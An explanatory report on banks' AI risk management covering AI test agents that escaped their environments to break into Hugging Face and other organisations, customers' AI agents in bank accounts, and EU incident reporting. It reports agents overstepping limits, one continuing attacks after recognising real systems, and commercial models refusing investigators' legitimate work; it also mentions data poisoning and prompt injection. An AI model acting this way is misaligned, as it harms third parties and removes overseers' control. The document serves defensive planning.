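A bank can shut down its own AI agent if it gets out of control, but it can't shut down a supplier's systems when the incident happens there. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. Many firms use it to download open-weight models, whose weights anyone can copy and run. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills when they escaped its test environment and used software flaws and stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems.

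### What the agents reached, and who noticed

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on Monday 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Security software raised alerts during the intrusion, but nobody connected them at the time because they didn't get a high enough priority, as the IT company noze explains in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

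The agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained production credentials and copied four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected to OpenAI's test, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They also read some records of search queries. Hugging Face published a timeline of the intrusion, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

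Hugging Face first told the public about the intrusion on 16 July, three days after cutting off the agents. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it said it had fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. It had found no tampering with public models but was still working out whether the agents had reached customer data. It advised customers to replace their access tokens, the long passwords that programs use to log in, and to review recent account activity.

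When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did not know that its own agents were responsible for the intrusion. It was asking, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that the intrusion came from its own test. OpenAI had received an alert about suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue.

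### The first day at a bank

Suppose a bank reads the notice on the morning of 16 July. It has to act without knowing who the intruder was or whether the supplier has found everything. The consultancy Deloitte advises banks to agree in advance who makes decisions about a weakness in shared infrastructure. Otherwise, a bank may wait for better information while its exposure grows.

The person in charge first needs to know which systems depend on the platform. A component inventory, which security teams often call a software bill of materials, lists the models, datasets and software packages in each system, with their versions, sources and owners. Searching it takes minutes, whereas staff without one have to ask every development team, and some of the people who chose the components may have left.

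The inventory will miss anything that staff installed without recording it, so the bank should also search its network records for computers that have contacted the platform. In this example, the two searches find four uses.

| System | What it takes from the platform | Decision on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint sorter | A model that the bank copied to its own store in March | Keep it running if the file passes a check |
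| Document reader | The newest version of a model, at every restart | Go back to a copy from before 9 July |
| Call summariser | Answers from a model that runs on the platform and receives customers' words | Suspend it and have staff write the notes |
| Staff experiments | Various models and packages | Disconnect any that can reach customer data |

Next, the bank replaces its credentials. The most urgent are passwords to the bank's own systems that someone has saved on the platform, for example to let an application there read a bank database, because a thief could use them to enter those systems directly. Tokens that can change files come next, because a thief could use one to replace a model that the bank's systems download. Staff then check the account's history for logins, downloads and changes that nobody at the bank made, going back to 9 July, the date of the agents' first known actions.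 If the supplier later finds that the intruder stayed longer than it thought, the bank has to replace the tokens again.

The bank also freezes downloads from the platform. It should first check whether the document reader downloads its model at every restart. If it does, the reader will fail to start during the freeze. A freeze also blocks security fixes, so the bank needs to set an end date and a way to approve a single urgent file.

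Staff then check every stored model against the hash the bank recorded when it first tested the model. A hash copied from the platform's website on 16 July is weaker evidence, since an intruder who could replace a model might also have replaced its hash. If the bank first downloaded a model between 9 and 13 July, it has no earlier hash and should ask the model's maker for one through another channel.

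If 40 employees each take 30 calls a day and spend two extra minutes per call on notes, suspending the call summariser adds 40 hours of work a day. The bank can sustain this for a week, but the detailed timeline came 11 days after the first notice. The bank therefore needs its own conditions for restarting the summariser, such as new tokens and the supplier's written confirmation that the intruder no longer has access.

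Before the end of the day, the bank should send the supplier written questions:

- When did the intruder first and last have access?
- Could the intruder change the files we downloaded, or only read them?
- What did you compare those files with to decide that they were unchanged?
- Which of our tokens, files and messages could the intruder see?
- How far back do your logs go, and could the intruder have edited them?

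The exact wording of the answers matters. As Dubach points out, a supplier can truthfully say "No unauthorized package shipped" even if an attacker could have changed one. At Hugging Face, the agents gained permission to change code. The company's review found no unauthorised changes, and its published packages matched the expected hashes, according to noze. The matching hashes are good evidence that those packages weren't altered, but it is harder to show that no data left the company, because an investigator can only find transfers that the logs recorded.

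### What the checks show about a tampered model

Suppose someone has altered the complaint sorter to mark any complaint containing a certain phrase as resolved. Whether a check reveals the change depends largely on when they made it.

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one the bank tested | Whether that file was safe |
| Maker's signature | The holder of the maker's private key approved the file | Whether the maker noticed a fault, or lost the key |
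| Provenance record | Who built the model, from which data, and who changed it | Whether the listed data were clean, or the record complete |
| Pinned version | The system loads one exact version | Whether that version has a flaw that a newer one fixes |
| Internal mirror | Which files the bank let in, and when | Whether they were already altered on arrival |

A hash shows only whether a file has changed, but it does so very reliably. The common SHA-256 hash has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so in practice an altered file will never have the same hash as the original. A signature also identifies the maker. If the maker keeps its private key off the platform, an intruder who controls the whole platform still can't sign a false model with it. Many open-weight models are unsigned, so the bank has to rely on its own records for those.

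A provenance record is most useful for models that others have changed since their original release. Developers often download an adapted or compressed copy that a third party made from a well-known company's model. The copy keeps the familiar name in its title, but the company never tested it. A good record shows that a third party modified the model, so the bank can get the original instead.

Pinning means instructing a system to load one exact version, usually identified by its hash, instead of the latest. If the bank had pinned the document reader's model, a bad version published on 12 July would not have reached the bank. A mirror is the bank's own store of approved files, from which all its systems download. It keeps those systems working during a freeze and gives the bank a single place to block a bad file. The mirror's own software also needs patching. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging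 Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a widely used program for storing and forwarding packages. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, has since fixed the flaw.

These checks don't help if someone tampered with the model before its maker signed it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that planting about 250 harmful documents in the training data was enough to make models of several sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters, produce nonsense whenever a chosen phrase appeared. A maker who overlooked such documents would unknowingly sign a poisoned model.

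Ordinary testing would probably miss the altered complaint sorter too, because a test set of 1,000 complaints is unlikely to contain the secret phrase. The bank has a better chance of noticing the effect if an employee reads 50 complaints marked as resolved each day. Wrongly closed ones will turn up eventually, whether the cause is tampering or an honest mistake.

### Anthropic's disclosure

The Hugging Face intrusion prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), it said that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic found the incidents on 23 and 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

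The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That does not fully explain them, since one model kept attacking after it had recognised that the systems were real. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler also warns clients against drawing too narrow a lesson, because an agent can use exposed credentials and ordinary outside services to carry out an attack.

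In the most instructive incident for a bank, a Claude model published a harmful software package on a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. A bank could have avoided the package by having its mirror hold every new package for seven days. Security companies examine new packages almost immediately, so the bank would have their findings before it installed anything. Urgent security fixes need a faster route, with a person approving each one.

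### What banks did

American Banker called Anthropic's incidents a warning to stay vigilant while adopting the technology (Crosman, 2026, *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks*). After the OpenAI incident, several US banks set up internal teams to examine their systems, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). Banks are now limiting which systems their agents can reach and how long they can keep working. They are also keeping passwords out of the agents' reach, separating test environments from daily operations and planning how to continue if they have to shut an agent down. One source told Reuters that the incident had made banks more hesitant to adopt the newest models.

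The report relies on unnamed sources, with some details coming from only one, and doesn't show how many banks have finished this work. The measures mostly concern the banks' own agents. They would limit the damage if a bank's agent behaved as OpenAI's did, but wouldn't show the bank which of its systems contain a model from Hugging Face.

*Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026) reports that large banks are also planning for the aftermath of a major AI incident, including how to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating. The banks said in October that they had seen no rogue agent activity or hack affecting customers' money. This is reassuring only if they would have noticed such incidents, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs.

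### Contract terms that matter

A firm that downloads free models from a public platform usually has to accept the platform's standard terms, so it must rely on its own inventory, mirror and checks. A bank that pays for a hosted model has more influence over the terms and should negotiate them before signing.

| Term | Weak wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | "Promptly" after the supplier confirms a breach | Within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion, including weekends |
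| Logs | A summary on request | The bank can export records of its own account, kept for at least a year |
| Model changes | An announcement on the supplier's website | 90 days' notice to a named contact, with both versions available for comparison |
| Exit | The bank may leave when the contract ends | The bank may leave after a serious incident, with its data and six months of continued service |

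Contracts should set notice periods in hours. Anthropic identified all three incidents by a Friday and told the organisations on the Monday. Under a contract that allowed three business days, it could have waited until Wednesday. US rules require certain service providers to tell banks as soon as possible about a computer security incident that materially disrupts their services for four hours or more, or is likely to. Data theft that doesn't disrupt services doesn't trigger this duty. European rules on technology suppliers require many contract terms of this kind.

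A short notice period doesn't help if the supplier hasn't noticed the incident, so it matters how long logs are kept. Anthropic found the April incidents in late July. If an affected organisation's hosting company kept logs for only 30 days, it would have deleted the records of the attack before anyone knew to look for them.

Suppliers should notify banks of changes to their safety filters as well as to their models. Hugging Face's investigators tried to use commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. A bank's fraud team could have the same problem if a supplier tightened a filter without notice and the model stopped processing scam emails. The contract should name someone at the supplier who can resolve such problems within hours.

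An exit clause is of little use to a bank that has no alternative to the supplier. The supplier can return documents and conversation records, but usually won't hand over the weights of a closed model, even one it has adapted with the bank's data. The bank should therefore keep its own copies of the instructions, test questions and training examples it would need to set up a replacement. It can test the exit once a year by running the service for a day without the supplier.

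The contract also has to state who is responsible for what. In April 2026, CrowdStrike, which sells services for governing the use of AI models, argued that builders are responsible for model safety and security companies are responsible for governing use (American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos*). This division leaves out the bank, which remains accountable whatever its suppliers agree.

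### Is a second supplier worth the cost?

Suppose a bank uses a supplier's model that is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If it adds a second supplier with the same downtime and independent failures, both would be down together for only about 13 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a cloud company that both use, that rises to about four and a half hours. Shared dependencies can remove much of the benefit of a second supplier, and a bank may not know about them unless it asks.

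On 20 October 2025, for example, a fault at Amazon's cloud business in Virginia disrupted the US trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood and, in the UK, Lloyds Banking Group's apps.

In the example, a second supplier prevents about 39 hours of outages a year. If it costs $300,000 a year in contracts, testing and maintenance, the decision depends on how much each hour of outage costs the bank. For a customer assistant whose outages cost $2,000 an hour, the bank would avoid about $80,000 in losses a year, so a manual fallback is the better choice. For a payment-screening system whose outages cost $40,000 an hour, the bank would avoid about $1.6 million in losses a year.

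Using a second supplier also has drawbacks that are harder to price. Another company receives customer data, and the bank has another set of credentials to protect. Instructions written for one model may work poorly with another, so developers have to test every change on both. If the bank never uses the spare model, it may discover during an emergency that the supplier has changed it. Sending 5% of ordinary work to the second supplier keeps the connection working.

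Financial firms also have few AI suppliers to choose from. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of all the suppliers that firms named. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in October 2025 that the financial sector's reliance on a few companies for chips, cloud computing and pre-trained models could create vulnerabilities. It also found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI. In April 2026, after Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model, an IBM executive warned against concentrating the understanding of advanced systems in a few companies, American Banker reported. IBM publishes open models, so it benefits if customers agree.

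Switching to another leading AI company may not avoid the kind of risk that prompted the switch. If a bank had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic on 22 July, Anthropic's disclosure would have followed eight days later. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing. A second supplier protects a bank much better against an outage, a sharp price rise or a cancelled contract than against a weakness in how the whole industry tests its models.

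An open-weight model on the bank's own computers may be a better backup for some work. Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after the commercial models refused. This also meant that the stolen credentials in the evidence never left its systems, and Hugging Face advises others to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. The bank would need suitable hardware and staff to run the model, and the answers may be weaker than those from the best commercial models. The bank would also probably download the model from a platform like Hugging Face, so it should get and check its copy well before the model is needed.

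## Outside AI agents in bank customers' accounts

A bank has contracts with its AI suppliers, but usually not with the maker of an AI agent a customer has chosen. In October 2026, several large US banks and brokers said they were blocking these agents from logging in to customers' accounts. Axios then reported that some agents had got in and that some appeared to go beyond their instructions. The reports do not identify any customer who lost money.

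### What the banks announced

JPMorgan Chase said on its 13 October earnings call that it would keep outside agents out of client accounts until its own protective tools were ready. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that the bank warned of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) describes the controls more narrowly, as applying to some services that use a customer's password.

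Bank of America told CNBC the next day that it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments that an AI system authorises. Citi said it did not let outside agents log in or make transactions, although customers could still give certain data-sharing companies read-only access. Within a week, four of the largest US banks made this distinction between viewing accounts and moving money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

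Richard Wurster, chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab, said he received a daily count of blocked agents. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) quotes him as saying it was "not many", because he thought few people used agents for their finances.

Banks also changed their contracts. Under terms that took effect on 24 November, Wells Fargo may treat an agent's requests as the customer's own and may block certain tools (Wells Fargo, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). The terms do not ban agents altogether. Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026) quotes stronger wording from the agreement, under which an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". Citi's new agreement cautions customers against using outside agents (PYMNTS, *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party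 AI Agents*, 2026). JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America have all warned customers that they could be liable for an agent's mistakes (Hindustan Times, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, 2026).

### What Axios reported

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by Axios on 22 October, that banks were detecting unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts. Unnamed sources told her that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users. One bank executive said their bank struggled to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent.

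| Claim | Who made it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Banks are blocking outside agents | Several banks by name, and unnamed sources | Strong |
| Customers have given agents their passwords | Unnamed sources in two news reports | Fairly strong |
| Some agents exceeded their instructions | Unnamed sources | Weak, with no case described |
| Agents caused customers to lose money | Nobody | None |

According to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026), Mills named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo as banks trying to contain the risk, but did not say which of them had found agents in accounts. Reuters had not independently confirmed the report. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", but sources said the bank had begun blocking outside agents.

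The story also does not identify the agents. Albu links the banks' concern to Meta's September launch of its Muse personal assistant, but does not say that Muse entered any account.

The word "unauthorised" can be misleading here. In most of the cases Mills describes, the customer had given the agent permission and a password, but the bank had not agreed. She also told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), that many cases involved customers giving a password to an agent the bank had not vetted.

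It is hard for a bank to assess whether an agent exceeded its instructions, because the bank can't normally see them. If a customer tells an agent to find the best savings rate and the agent moves $5,000 overnight, the bank may conclude that the agent acted without permission, even if the customer is happy with the transfer. Someone has to compare the agent's actions with the customer's instructions to establish that it disobeyed.

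### A valid login with unknown instructions

Suppose that at 2 a.m. a payment of $4,800 goes to a new payee after a login from the customer's own computer with the correct password. The customer may be paying a builder. An AI agent may be paying the builder at the customer's request, or it may have misread an invoice or followed a prompt injection on a web page. A thief may have taken over the computer. The bank's records could look almost the same in every case.

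The bank can hold the payment and end the session, but it can't switch off the agent, which still has the password and can log in again. If the bank forces a password change, the customer may give the agent the new one.

Staff should therefore phone the customer on the number in the bank's records rather than send a message in the app's chat, which the agent could answer. Staff need to ask whether the customer used an agent, what it was supposed to do and whether it still has permission. The customer should save the conversation with the agent and help the bank request logs from the agent's maker, as after an upload to a personal AI account.

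Morrison Foerster notes that, under the OCC's guide for examiners, a bank's plans for handling failures may cover outside agents. But the guide can't settle whether a bank must let an agent into a customer's account or who pays for the agent's mistakes.

### Detecting automated sessions

Software often behaves differently from a person. It may fill in a form instantly, open pages at regular intervals or connect from a data centre. A bank can score these signs and block sessions that look automated.

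An agent working in the customer's own browser is harder to spot, because it uses the customer's device and home connection. Password managers and screen readers also fill in or read pages in unusual ways, so a strict detector could lock out customers who use no agent. Even a perfect detector would show only that software was at work, not whether the customer had consented.

A daily count of blocked agents, like Schwab's, leaves out the ones that got through. A bank can estimate how many it missed by having staff run common agents on test accounts. If the detector catches 120 of 200 test sessions, or 60%, and blocks 30 customers' agents a day, the daily total is probably about 50 (30 ÷ 0.6), including about 20 that got through. The estimate will be too low if customers use agents harder to detect than those the staff tried.

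### Limiting sessions and confirming payments

When a bank is unsure who or what is controlling a session, it can let the session continue with fewer powers. It might still show balances but block new payees, large transfers and changes to the customer's phone number. The phone number matters because whoever controls it can receive the bank's security codes.

These limits don't protect privacy, since an agent with read-only access may still send years of statements to its developer. They also let small losses add up, so a faulty agent with a $200 daily limit could pay out $6,000 in a month.

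Bank of America wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. For example, the bank could show the payee and the amount in its app on the customer's phone and wait for approval. A code sent by text message is weaker, because an agent that can read the customer's messages can copy the code, and the code doesn't show what the payment is for.

Separate confirmation would stop many wrong payments but not all. If an agent has accepted a fake invoice, the customer may accept it too. An agent that controls the phone might confirm the payment itself. Requiring confirmation also makes the agent less useful to someone who wants bills paid while they are in hospital.

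### An official connection

Banks can instead give an agent its own way in. The customer would not have to share a password:

1. The customer asks the agent to connect to the bank.
2. The agent sends the customer to the bank's own login page.
3. The customer logs in there and chooses which accounts the agent may use, what it may do and for how long.
4. The bank gives the agent a digital key that carries only those permissions.
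5. The customer or the bank can cancel the key at any time without changing the password.

If each agent has its own digital identity, the bank knows which agent made each request and can block one faulty agent without locking out the customer. Daly (2026) suggests in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* that such identities could address many of the current problems.

Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions* already set out which data the bank will share with an outside company, what the company may use it for and how the customer can end the connection. The bank's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) lets customers appoint people as delegates, who can either only view an account or also make transactions. Each delegate needs a separate username and password. An AI agent could have a similar status, with a spending limit added.

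An official connection limits what an agent can do, but the agent can still make mistakes within those limits. An agent with permission to pay up to $500 can still pay $500 to the wrong electricity company. Cancelling the key also doesn't retrieve data that the agent's maker has already copied. Someone also has to decide which agents may connect. A large company can pass a bank's security review and sign a contract, but a free agent that a customer runs at home may have no company behind it to do either. If the official route is too restrictive, some customers will keep sharing passwords.

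Beliūnas (2026) writes in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that some of the banks blocking agents are also helping to design an official route for Meta's agents.

### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rule, Regulation E, cover most electronic payments from US consumers' accounts. When a thief uses a stolen password, a customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft generally loses no more than $50. The limit rises to $500 after that. If the customer does not report a problem within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it, there may be no limit on losses from later payments.

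The protection covers payments made by someone else without the customer's authority. It generally excludes payments made by a person the customer gave the password to, even if that person goes further than the customer allowed, unless the customer had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission.

| Event | Likely treatment under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| A thief steals the password and makes a payment | Unauthorised, so the customer's loss is limited |
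| The customer gives an agent the password, and it pays the wrong person | Probably authorised, so the customer bears the loss |
| The agent pays again after the customer has told the bank to stop accepting it | Probably unauthorised |
| Hidden text on a web page makes the agent pay a criminal | Unsettled |

The last case is difficult because the customer gave the password to the agent, but the criminal caused the payment. Under guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is in charge of Regulation E, a payment is unauthorised if a criminal tricks a customer into revealing a password and then uses it, but here the criminal never had the password. Regulation E also refers to a "person" who receives the password. This could mean the agent's maker, but it fits poorly if the agent runs entirely on the customer's computer.

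An unnamed person in the banking industry told Dunya News that payments cannot be considered unauthorised if the customer shared the password. That is broadly right, but there are exceptions for fraud and for customers who have withdrawn permission. Banks should record the exact time when a customer says an agent may no longer act, because it can decide who bears the loss if the agent makes another transfer.

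A bank's contract can't remove these protections, because the 1978 act bars customers from waiving their rights under it. The new terms may still discourage people from making valid claims. By December 2026, California was examining whether large banks were unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents onto customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

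### The right to use one's own data

Section 1033 of the 2010 US Dodd-Frank Act entitles consumers to electronic copies of their account information, subject to the CFPB's rules. The law defines "consumer" to include an agent or representative acting for an individual. Congress wrote that definition with people and companies in mind, and it is unclear how far it covers software.

In October 2024, the CFPB finalised a rule that would have required banks to share a customer's data free of charge with companies the customer had authorised, for up to a year at a time. Banks sued, and the CFPB decided to reconsider the rule. In August 2025, it asked the public who should count as a customer's representative and whether banks could charge fees. That October, a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency had finished reconsidering it.

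Even the 2024 rule would not have settled the dispute over agents, because it covered access to information and gave no outside company the right to log in and move money. According to Albu, officials privately welcomed the banks' restrictions in October 2026, but thought the law might need clarifying on how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable for the systems' errors.

### The arguments over blocking

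Banks argue that a shared password lets an agent do everything the customer can, and that banks may face the fraud claims and complaints when something goes wrong. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, called letting in any outside agent "just too risky" for clients and the bank. Privacy is also a concern, because one bank statement can reveal a customer's salary, medical bills and political donations to a company the bank has never checked.

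Supporters of open access reply that the money and the data belong to the customer. The Financial Technology Association, whose members include companies that use bank data, went to court to defend the 2024 rule. In November 2025, in a similar dispute over shopping, Amazon told the AI company Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' Amazon accounts. Perplexity answered that an agent acting for a user should have the same permissions as that user. Banks don't apply this principle to people who act for a customer. At Wells Fargo, for example, a customer's accountant is supposed to log in as a delegate, not as the customer.

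Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, and Apollo's chief economist warned that agents could automatically move idle cash to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, a customer would earn $400 a year at 4% instead of $10. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and the economist estimated that paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings. McKinsey said banks that fail to adapt could lose up to $170 billion, according to Bloomberg's *McKinsey Says Bank Profits Face Possible $170 Billion AI Hit* (2025). Meanwhile, several banks are building their own AI assistants, Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna*.

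The security concerns can be valid despite this motive. Blocking shared passwords is reasonable even if it also protects deposits, because a bank can't limit or cancel an agent's access separately from the customer's when the agent logs in as the customer. The case for refusing every transfer through an official connection is weaker. A transfer to the customer's own verified savings account at another bank carries little risk of fraud, but it costs the first bank the most. Banks that let approved agents pay bills but not make that transfer are probably protecting their deposits more than their customers.

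## Reporting AI failures to authorities in the European Union and India

In most countries, authorities learn of an AI failure at a financial firm only if it also counts as another kind of incident, such as a computer breakdown or a data leak. If a customer's AI agent pays the wrong person, the payment may therefore never appear in any official count of AI failures. The European Union (EU) has one reporting law for all serious technology incidents at financial firms, whether or not they involve AI. In August 2025, an expert committee set up by India's central bank proposed separate reports for AI incidents.

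### What counts as a major incident in the EU

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, brokers, fund managers and most other financial firms in the EU. It defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's network and information systems and harms its data or services. Firms must record every incident but report only major ones.

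Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), an incident is major if it affects a critical service and meets at least two of the six thresholds below. Critical services include any financial service that requires authorisation. If a successful hack affects a critical service and could lead to data loss, it is major even if it meets no other threshold.

| Criterion | Threshold |
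|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of the financial firms involved in it; more than 10% of its average daily transactions, by number or value; or any especially important client |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that would materially affect the business |
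| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime in a system that supports a critical or important function |
| Geography | An impact in at least two EU countries |
| Data | Harm to data that affects the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | More than €100,000, including lost revenue and compensation |

A firm must also report smaller incidents as one major incident if two or more occur within six months, have the same apparent cause and together pass the test. For example, a chatbot might quote an old interest rate in March and again in July because the same document update failed. All but the smallest firms must check for such patterns every month.

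The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires three reports:

- The first is due within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm became aware of it. It describes what happened and how the firm found out.
- The intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first, even if nothing has changed. It covers the affected systems, the effect on clients and any temporary measures. The firm has to update it when normal service returns.
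- The final report is due within a month of the latest intermediate report and gives the root causes and the costs.

If a firm takes more than 24 hours to decide that an incident is major, the first report is due four hours after that decision. A slow decision can therefore delay the report, much as a slow decision on materiality can delay a US company's report to investors. A firm should record when the incident passed each threshold to show that it did not stall.

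### A faulty credit model, hour by hour

Suppose a bank built its credit model on annual income, and an update makes the live system send the model monthly income instead. Every applicant appears to earn a twelfth of their real income. The bank receives 60 online applications an hour, and the model wrongly rejects half of them. About 2,400 people are using the loan service, and the bank has listed lending as a critical function.

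| Time | What happens | Effect under DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 08:00 | The faulty update goes live | The incident begins |
| 10:30 | An analyst notices that approvals have collapsed | The bank is aware, so the first report is due by 10:30 on Friday at the latest |
| 11:00 | Staff take the model offline and close the application page | Downtime begins |
| 13:00 | The page is still closed | Downtime passes two hours, the first threshold |
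| 13:30 | The number of people affected reaches 240 | The next person takes it past 10% of clients, the second threshold |
| 14:00 | The incident team classifies the incident as major | The first report is now due by 18:00 |
| 17:30 | The bank sends the first report | The intermediate report is due by 17:30 on Sunday |
| Friday 09:00 | The page reopens with the previous version | The bank still has to reconsider the wrong rejections |
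| Sunday 17:00 | The bank sends the intermediate report | Banks get no extra time at weekends for this report |
| Monday 16:00 | Staff decide the last delayed application | Downtime ends, and the bank sends an update |
| One month later | The bank sends the final report | The reporting is complete |

Of the 240 people, the model wrongly rejected 90 between 08:00 and 11:00, and the other 150 could not apply over the next two and a half hours. The bank also has to tell affected clients without undue delay, because the incident harms their financial interests.

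This example treats applicants as clients, but the regulation does not say whether they are. If the bank instead compared the 240 people with all 40,000 of its borrowers, the share would be 0.6%, and the incident would have passed only one threshold by Thursday afternoon. Complaints or costs might still make it major later.

A good fallback could also have kept the incident below the reporting threshold. If the previous version had taken over at 11:00, there would have been no downtime, and the 90 wrong rejections would have affected less than 4% of clients. This would have been much better for applicants, but the supervisor and other banks might never have heard about the fault.

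### A biased model that never breaks down

Suppose a model approves 60% of men but only 45% of women equally likely to repay. Over nine months, 10,000 women apply, and the model wrongly rejects about 1,500 of them, while the service runs without interruption and returns scores on time.

This case could easily pass two thresholds, because it lasted far longer than 24 hours and the bank has probably failed to meet its legal duty not to discriminate. It is less clear that it was an incident at all, because DORA's definition requires an event that compromises the security of the firm's systems.

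Whether DORA applies may depend on what caused the bias, even though the women lose the same loans in either case. If an update stopped matching credit records for people who had changed their surname after marriage, that data fault would fit the definition fairly well. If the model learned the bias from old lending decisions, the system worked as built, and the bank has a good argument that DORA does not apply.

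DORA's reporting rules cover an agent's wrong payments more easily. For banks and payment firms, the rules extend to payment incidents "whether ICT-related or not" (ICT stands for information and communication technology), so an incident can count even if it doesn't compromise security. In the earlier example of a refund agent, slow containment led to 3,600 wrong refunds worth $216,000. That is six times the normal daily total of 600 refunds, and the cost is probably above €100,000, so the bank would very likely have to report the incident. With fast containment, the agent made 160 wrong refunds at a cost of $9,600. That exceeds the transaction threshold but not the cost threshold, so the bank might not have to report the incident.

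### The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, could cover the biased model. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Systems that assess a person's creditworthiness are generally high-risk, but fraud detection systems are not. A bank that builds its own credit model counts as the provider, while a bank that uses a supplier's model is a "deployer".

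Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, severe disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Reports are due within two to 15 days, depending on the incident's type and severity, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says the reporting duty should give authorities early warning of harmful patterns and make providers accountable. The Commission published a reporting template with the draft, according to its *AI Act* (2025).

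Financial firms would have a narrower reporting duty under the AI Act because they already report under DORA, which the draft names as an equivalent regime, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). They would report under the AI Act only if an incident affects fundamental rights, for example through discriminatory loan approvals, A&O Shearman explains. A firm would therefore report the income error to its financial supervisor under DORA and the biased model to the AI Act authority.

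Taylor Wessing also points out that, before informing the authorities, a provider must not alter the system in ways that could obscure the cause of the failure. A bank can still switch the model off to protect applicants, but it should save an exact copy before repairing it.

Firms that buy AI models could face a shorter reporting deadline than the firms that make them. Under the draft, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider within 24 hours, or take over the provider's duties if it cannot reach the provider. AFME (2025), which represents large banks in Europe, objected that providers have 15 days to report. The shorter deadline makes some sense, because a provider cannot investigate a fault it has not heard about. But a bank may need more than a day to establish that a high rejection rate reflects discrimination rather than a change in who applied.

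#### The 2026 change to the timetable

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and several other uses.

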